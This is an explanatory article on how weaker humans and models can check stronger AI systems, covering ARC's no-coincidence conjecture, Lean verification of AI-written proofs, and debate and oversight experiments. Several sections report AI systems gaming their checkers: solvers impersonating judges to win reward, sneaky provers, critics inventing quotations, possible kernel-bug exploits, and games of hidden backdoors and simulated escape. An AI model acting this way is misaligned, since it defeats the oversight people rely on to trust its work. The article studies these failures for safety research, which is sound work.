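ARC has since focused on whether unusual behaviour always has an explanation that a computer could check. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Milder coincidences need no reason because, as Hilton points out, if about 1,000 simple possibilities each have a 1% chance, around ten should occur anyway.

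Neyman turned the principle into a precise statement in February 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads C and an advice string π, such that

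- for every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Neyman suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates, with random wiring and each gate chosen from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

Such a circuit would be extremely unlikely to have property P by chance. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same. About 1,000 of those inputs should therefore give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Real circuits have the property more often than that, but for visible reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

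An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could have handled that version without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling does not work for P, because when n = 100 only about one output in 2¹⁰⁰ would match.

V is allowed to be wrong about some circuits. Some circuits leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest, and about 37% of these would have property P by chance. V must accept the ones with P, and may end up accepting the others as well. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. It would mean that short proofs exist for claims such as "no input satisfies this formula".

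The advice string therefore need not be a proof. Neyman describes it as a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity from the structure of a computation by treating its parts as independent unless there is a known reason not to. Suppose a model causes a disaster only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. A tester could multiply these probabilities to get an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples, whereas observing one such disaster would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

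### Evidence for and against

A trained network is also an extreme coincidence, since random weights almost never perform as well. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) argue in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and AI models probably contain some.

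The best-supported part of the case for the conjecture is that random circuits behave as it requires. Dunbar and Aaronson cite *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) for a proof that the outputs are nearly independent, which makes P rare. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) shows that, with high probability, a random reversible circuit has no equivalent reversible circuit whose gate count is smaller by more than a polynomial factor in the number of bits. Neither result shows that the exceptional circuits with property P have a short explanation. The evidence for that is mostly the history of mathematics, where surprising patterns have usually turned out to have reasons, and some small experiments. Neyman reports that small circuits with the property, generated in one particular way, had very obvious structure.

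In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona (2025) is inclined to think the conjecture is false but notes that refuting it would be hard. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short proof of it, and a verifier that accepts only such proofs satisfies both conditions. A refutation would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, and so P ≠ NP. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because they could not rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance.

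Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks, in which the rare property is that no input in a chosen set produces an all-negative output. They show that wide random networks give nearly independent outputs only if the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Ordinary ReLU fails this condition. As layers are added, a ReLU network's outputs for different inputs become more alike, so a pattern across many inputs would be less of a coincidence.

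Current interpretability methods often fail the requirement that V reject most random circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how several standard techniques produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. By contrast, Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, a tester would still need to work out how the neurons act together on untried inputs.

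### Estimates that don't rely on samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made recent progress on a related goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is that for any type of network, some estimator can use the weights and a short explanation to predict the average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. The estimator is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a circuit outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, but the explanation so far predicts an average of 0, the estimator adds only those 100 cases to its total and needs a structural reason to extend the pattern to other inputs. Good behavior on every test would therefore barely change the estimator's prediction of how a model behaves on other inputs.

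In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. Their method starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each unit, how pairs of units vary together and, if there is enough computing, more complicated statistics. They proved that for a network of fixed depth with n units per layer, and a sufficiently small target error, the method needs about n times less computing than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also beat sampling in experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, which safety testers most need to estimate.

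Random networks contain no learned structure, so they need no explanation. Winer wrote in June that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires the estimator to use structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

A trained model's weights may be unreadable in the worst case, so ARC plans to build the explanation during training, recording each new piece of structure as the model acquires it. This would also address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to extract information a model has learned when its overseers cannot check its answers. In Winer's example, a model's plan involves a chemical that improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer. If the model learned about the damage in training, the explanation would include that fact, and the plan's estimated risk would reflect it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026)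 thinks it very likely that good explanations exist but less than 50% likely that finding them is feasible. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

Even if the plan works, ARC expects that building the explanation could take as much computing as training the model. A tester with limited computing would have to get the explanation from the developer. The no-coincidence conjecture would not protect her if the developer were dishonest, because V only has to reject 99% of random circuits, and a dishonest developer would not choose a circuit at random.

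## Checking AI-written mathematics by machine

Unlike a heuristic explanation, a complete mathematical proof would protect a tester from a dishonest developer, because it is valid whoever wrote it and a much weaker machine can check it. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs millions of lines long, and ordinary computers checked them within a day. This is the clearest working example of a weak tester checking a much stronger prover.

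A machine-checkable proof resembles an NP certificate. The verifier reads every step and uses no randomness, so the guarantee holds without a hardness assumption, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. This requires more reading than Kilian's protocol, in which the verifier reads only a sample of the proof.

### How Lean works

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

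A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) starts with the statement 2 = 2. A user who has no proof yet can write "sorry" in place of one, and Lean treats the theorem as unfinished. Replacing "sorry" with "rfl", short for reflexivity, proves the theorem, since everything equals itself.

Inside a proof assistant of this kind, a proof is an object, and the statement determines what kind of object it has to be. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof that every multiple of 4 is even is a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. If the function is given the number 12 and a proof that 16 is a multiple of 4, the step fails because the proof is about a different number. A small program called the kernel checks for such mismatches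 throughout the proof.

People and AI systems rarely write proof objects directly. They write short commands, which parts of Lean outside the kernel turn into a proof object. The kernel checks the finished object regardless of how it was produced, so as long as the kernel is correct, an error in those other parts cannot make a false theorem pass.

### What the tester still has to trust

The tester relies on the kernel, on the axioms, and on the match between the formal statement and the intended one.

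In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a programming error in its kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated error. The Lean developers had a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

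In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson argued that Lean puts too much into its kernel. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. But soon afterwards, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more errors in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

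A capable prover might look for such errors instead of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try this without being asked. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly succeed, but sees no sign that any has.

The axioms are easier to inspect because Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. The list would show whether a forger had assumed the theorem as an extra axiom or left a "sorry" anywhere in a million lines.

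No program can confirm that a statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody could prove it, so someone would probably notice the mistake.

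Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem had required a, b and c to be prime. They cannot all be odd, because two odd numbers add up to an even one, so one of them is 2. It cannot be c, which is the largest, so let a = 2. Then b and c are both odd and c is at least b + 2, so cⁿ is at least (b + 2)ⁿ, which is greater than bⁿ + 2ⁿ. Lean would certify this proof, and a careless reader might take it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

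### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean source. The source has 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files.

Volunteers began checking the proof the same day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports checks run at MIT on the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. The checker nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, a newer checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness, took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads and needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. If the work divided evenly, one thread would take about 37 hours with nanoda and three and a half hours with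 con-leche. Lean's official kernel, which uses a single thread on the exported file, was still running that evening.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent from the same family as the prover, so it was important for other people to repeat them. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the source and obtained the same exported file. The official kernel had also accepted the proof by the time the communities certified it on 21 November.

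Finding a proof can take far more computing than checking one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked at once for some 88 hours on OpenAI's September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down.

The people who certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had to check what its 17.4 million lines proved, but they did not have to read them all. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the source, shows that two files contain the whole claim. The definition of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s = 1 or s = −2(n + 1) for some natural number n.

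A reader can check each part of this definition. The expression −2(n + 1) gives the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the "+ 1" is there because n starts at 0. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point.

The reader must also be sure that Alpöge's source uses this definition and not a different one that looks like it. Volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the source proves exactly that statement. Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. The final checks used the exported file, which contains only data, so malicious code in the source could not interfere with them.

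An author who writes a statement and its proof together can weaken the statement until a proof works. Fixing the statement in advance prevents this. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 2,615 problem statements in Lean, including 1,029 open conjectures, that any prover can attempt.

### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October was harder to check. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. According to Aaronson, several AI results had needed retraction by 20 November, and none of them had a Lean certificate.

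A paper can be described as "checked in Lean" when its main theorem has not been checked. Buzzard writes on Xena that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One example is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, where the main theorem in the Lean file is only a corollary from the paper.

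A certificate also does not cover the argument in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the model returned a correct proof rather than a translation of the false one. Bastounis et al. also found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, where one estimate needs four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they say the certificate cannot establish that it is correct.

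A missing proof doesn't show whether a model failed to find one or found one and withheld it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and according to Computational Complexity, the model solved under 10% of them.

### Certified but not understood

The Unique Games proof came with a Lean certificate, but it was still hard to read. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, looked at the paper on the night of its release. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. She complained that it cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out the proof. When she asked Astra what completeness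 and soundness one component achieved, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper. The proof relies on a new error-correcting code that she found bizarre. She thought a proof using a more natural code might exist, and that there was a lot to learn from this one.

The certificate can establish whether the theorem is true, but Moshkovitz also wanted to know why the obstacles she knew about did not apply. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes a similar gap between checking a proof and understanding it. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a manuscript by Johan Håstad, but he could not explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked.

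Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof. This may not matter to a tester who only needs to know whether a theorem holds, but it matters to anyone who wants to adapt the proof or judge what else it implies.

### Why some statements are expensive

Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity concerns BPP, the class of problems that an efficient method can solve using coin flips, with a small chance of error. A proof by Clemens Lautemann replaces the coin flips with the claim that there are strings z₁, …, z_m such that, for every string y, the method accepts when it uses at least one of z₁ ⊕ y, …, z_m ⊕ y as its coin flips. Here zᵢ ⊕ y is y with its bits flipped wherever zᵢ has a 1.

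If the right answer is yes, almost all coin flips lead the method to accept, so some set of m strings z works for every y. If the right answer is no, at most a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of coin flips lead it to accept, where n is the input length. Any m strings z then work for at most a fraction m × 2⁻ⁿ of the y's, which is less than all of them for large n.

Fortnow found that Claude could formalise this probability argument without much trouble, although short inputs need separate treatment (with m = n³ and n = 9, for example, m × 2⁻ⁿ is greater than 1). The main difficulty was proving that flipping the bits and combining the answers takes polynomial time, a step so obvious that he had left it out of his written proof. A formal proof needs an exact definition of polynomial time and a construction that satisfies it. Under one standard definition, which builds efficient functions from a few basic operations,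 Fortnow had to define four helper functions before he could express ⊕.

AI has made writing formal proofs much faster. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, while Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But people still have to check the definitions. The company Axiom's formal classification of the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

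Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. However, a definition that admitted too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a poorly run effort to formalise everything would more likely than not do lasting damage.

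### Programs, plans and advice

If we can state exactly what a program must do, whether it does so is a mathematical question. For example, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

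The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler error would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof.

A checker must also accept valid proofs, which consistency does not guarantee. The version of con-leche that came with Lean in November lacked support for one kind of definition and could not process the Riemann proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version. The evidence that con-leche accepts valid proofs comes from trying it on large libraries, since the theorem establishes only soundness.

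Most programs have longer specifications, with more room for mistakes. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but still allows the program to send a copy of the data to a stranger. A reader's comment on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests that making proofs easier to produce will help, because people can revise a specification and quickly see what follows from it.

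Advice, plans and research judgements have no comparable formal statement. Lean could check that a hospital's new rota stays within budget and never gives a nurse two shifts at once. But to prove that patients will recover sooner under the rota, a prover would need axioms about nurses, patients and diseases. The tester would have to judge whether those axioms were true, because the kernel cannot check them. A prover could also choose axioms that favoured its own plan, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

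## Experiments with weaker judges and stronger models

When Lean cannot check a claim, a person or another model has to judge the arguments for it. To study how well weaker judges do this, researchers show them a stronger model's answer or argument on a question with a known answer, then check whether the judge's verdict is correct. The results depend heavily on what made the judge weaker.

### Hiding a text from the judge

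In an early experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of a language model argued for different answers and could quote the story, and a program checked the quotations against the text. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

Withholding a text from a judge limits her information, while a weaker judge has less ability to reason about the information she has. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a mutiny in advance. A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell, but she can answer once a debater quotes the line in which the captain opens a letter of warning. She could have found that line herself if she had been given the book. Quotations won't help a judge who has every line of a technical argument but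 can't tell whether step nine follows from step eight. Khan's judges lacked the text, so they resemble the judges in the debate theorems who read only a few bits of a long record. People who oversee a much more capable system will often have the text but be unable to follow it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested weaker models as judges on mathematics, coding and logic questions with nothing hidden from the judge. On these questions, debate showed smaller gains over consultancy, the usual baseline in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. It also did not consistently beat letting the judge answer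 alone.

### Weaker judges with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole task and the stronger model's answer, and asked it whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer. In debate, another instance of the same model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. The judge's score in the table averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

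| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge's score, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
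| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. The gap in solving ability does not predict which pairings benefit, since the code pairing that gained 14 points had the narrowest gap. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all of this drop came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference.

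People can also be weak judges because they are not experts. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Each debate set a true statement against a false one about a little-known technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about it. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

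The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the final score is modest. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges and, if so, judges guessing at random would score at least as well about 9% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that debate can weaken a false belief than that it reliably leads people to the truth.

Model judges in the same study started with much more knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so it abandoned many correct answers after reading the debates. One debater in every pair had to defend the false statement, whereas the critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues could agree with a correct answer.

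A weak judge may find cooperation between models easier to follow than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative format improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge and worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. As in refereed delegation, though, the models will not dispute a mistake they both make.

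### Accepting only some answers

A tester can leave some questions undecided. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used a procedure modelled on interactive proofs to decide which of a model's answers to rely on. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier, usually a smaller model, then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. The overseer relies on an answer only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it.

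On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 77% of them unchanged. Of those, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. When GPT-5.4-mini checked GPT-5.4, it accepted only 43% of the answers, and 97.6% of those were right.

A baseline with no verifier did better than Haiku. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept the 72% of questions on which all eight answers agreed. Sonnet got 91.5% of those right. Requiring Haiku to make at least one challenge raised accuracy on the questions it approved to 89.9%, but it approved only 65% of questions. Haiku's checks took three to six model calls per question instead of eight, and they caught different mistakes. On the 54% of questions that both methods approved, Sonnet was right 96.3% of the time.

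On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, Sonnet's answers were less likely to be right if Haiku accepted them. Haiku accepted 31% of the answers unchanged, and only 15.2% of those were right, about 7 percentage points less than among the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it could partly assess and accepted claims it could not assess at all. But with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59.0% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the others.

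Sedoc and colleagues describe this reversal as a warning sign that needs no answer key, but calculating the difference in accuracy requires one. If no person could answer the questions, an overseer would see only that Haiku had accepted 31% of the answers.

### Oversight as a contest between rated players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap between overseer and model grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a usually stronger Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

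1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Every model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies.

They expect a game rating to stay flat while models are too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when models play perfectly. They tested this on a game where players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in that sequence and eventually 21, so greater capability doesn't help a model that has worked this out. Programs that language models wrote to play the game roughly followed the expected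 pattern.

Engels and colleagues then measured four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | Guard's task | What greater general ability did | Predicted success across a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | Helped both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helped Guards only | 51.7% |
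| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Helped both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | Helped Guards, hardly affected Houdinis | 9.4% |

The percentages are predictions from the fitted ratings, not results of games. They assume a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose that Guards have a 600-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and that game ratings rise point for point with general ratings. Crossing a general gap of 400 in one step then succeeds 76% of the time. Two steps of 200 succeed 83% of the time, but four steps of 100 succeed only 80%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. The predictions in the table use the best number of steps for each game.

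Debate's 51.7% is only slightly better than chance, because a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. In the other three games, a random player would almost never win. Some of the debate tests also hid an article from the judge, so their results reflect a gap in information as well as a gap in ability.

The backdoor trend may be a poor guide to today's models. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid the working ones any better, and today's models rarely struggle with programs of that size. The predictions also treat the steps of a chain as independent, and the Houdinis misbehaved only because they were instructed to.

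### Training a model against a weak judge

A judge who performs well on a fixed set of answers may do worse on answers from a model trained to win her approval. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the easier case, in which the supervisor's answers are fixed in advance. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its supervisor. They measured success by comparing the supervisor with the stronger model trained on true answers, and calculating how much of that performance gap the stronger model recovers when trained on the supervisor's labels instead. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the stronger model scores 80% when trained on true answers but 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

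Because the labels were fixed, GPT-4 could not look for answers that would fool its supervisor. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied models that had been rewarded for human approval. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer, so the gap between evaluator and model came from limited time. The training did not make the models more accurate, but after it people mistook wrong answers for right ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

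Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model as a "helpful" prover, rewarding it for correct solutions that a much smaller verifier model could check. They also trained it as a "sneaky" prover that tried to get wrong solutions accepted, and retrained the verifier on the results. On school mathematics problems, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's.

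Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems alone, and the model in training soon overtook it. In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution and earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

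In the baseline, the solver learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions included them by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop training the baseline.

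This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players. They report that Wells and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also raised the solver's accuracy but ended up with a critic that won through spurious objections.

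Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. With this weaker judge, letting the solver answer the critic helped, although the critic often bluffed and invented quotations. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even though they made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

### How the theory's assumptions fared

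Debate theorems assume that a debater does best by being honest. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training for the judge's approval overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. This supports the assumption for mathematics problems that the judge can often solve without help. However, an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model has learned. Also, with the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead was still inventing errors at the end of training.

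Completeness did not hold reliably, because being able to identify the right answer was not enough for the critic to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic to classify solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

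The usual argument for using several judges assumes that their mistakes are independent. Carro and colleagues made panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and planted a false belief in nearly half or just over half of each panel. Majority voting after the debates was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. Discussion among the judges lowered accuracy slightly, and judges in a correct minority changed their minds more often than judges in a mistaken minority. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. All these panels are artificial because the false beliefs were planted.

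None of these experiments tested soundness in the theorists' sense, because they tried only a few models with a few sets of instructions. Sedoc and colleagues assume an honest prover and say that a strategic one could defeat their method. The experiments also didn't measure how often real arguments are stable enough for prover–estimator debate, or whether a trained debater would learn to hide a flaw where neither side could find it. Mathematics problems with short solutions give a debater little room to hide a flaw.

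### Evaluators of current systems

People who evaluate frontier models can lack information, time and known correct answers all at once. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. The arrangement was close to consultancy, since Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion and supplied both the argument and the evidence.

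METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

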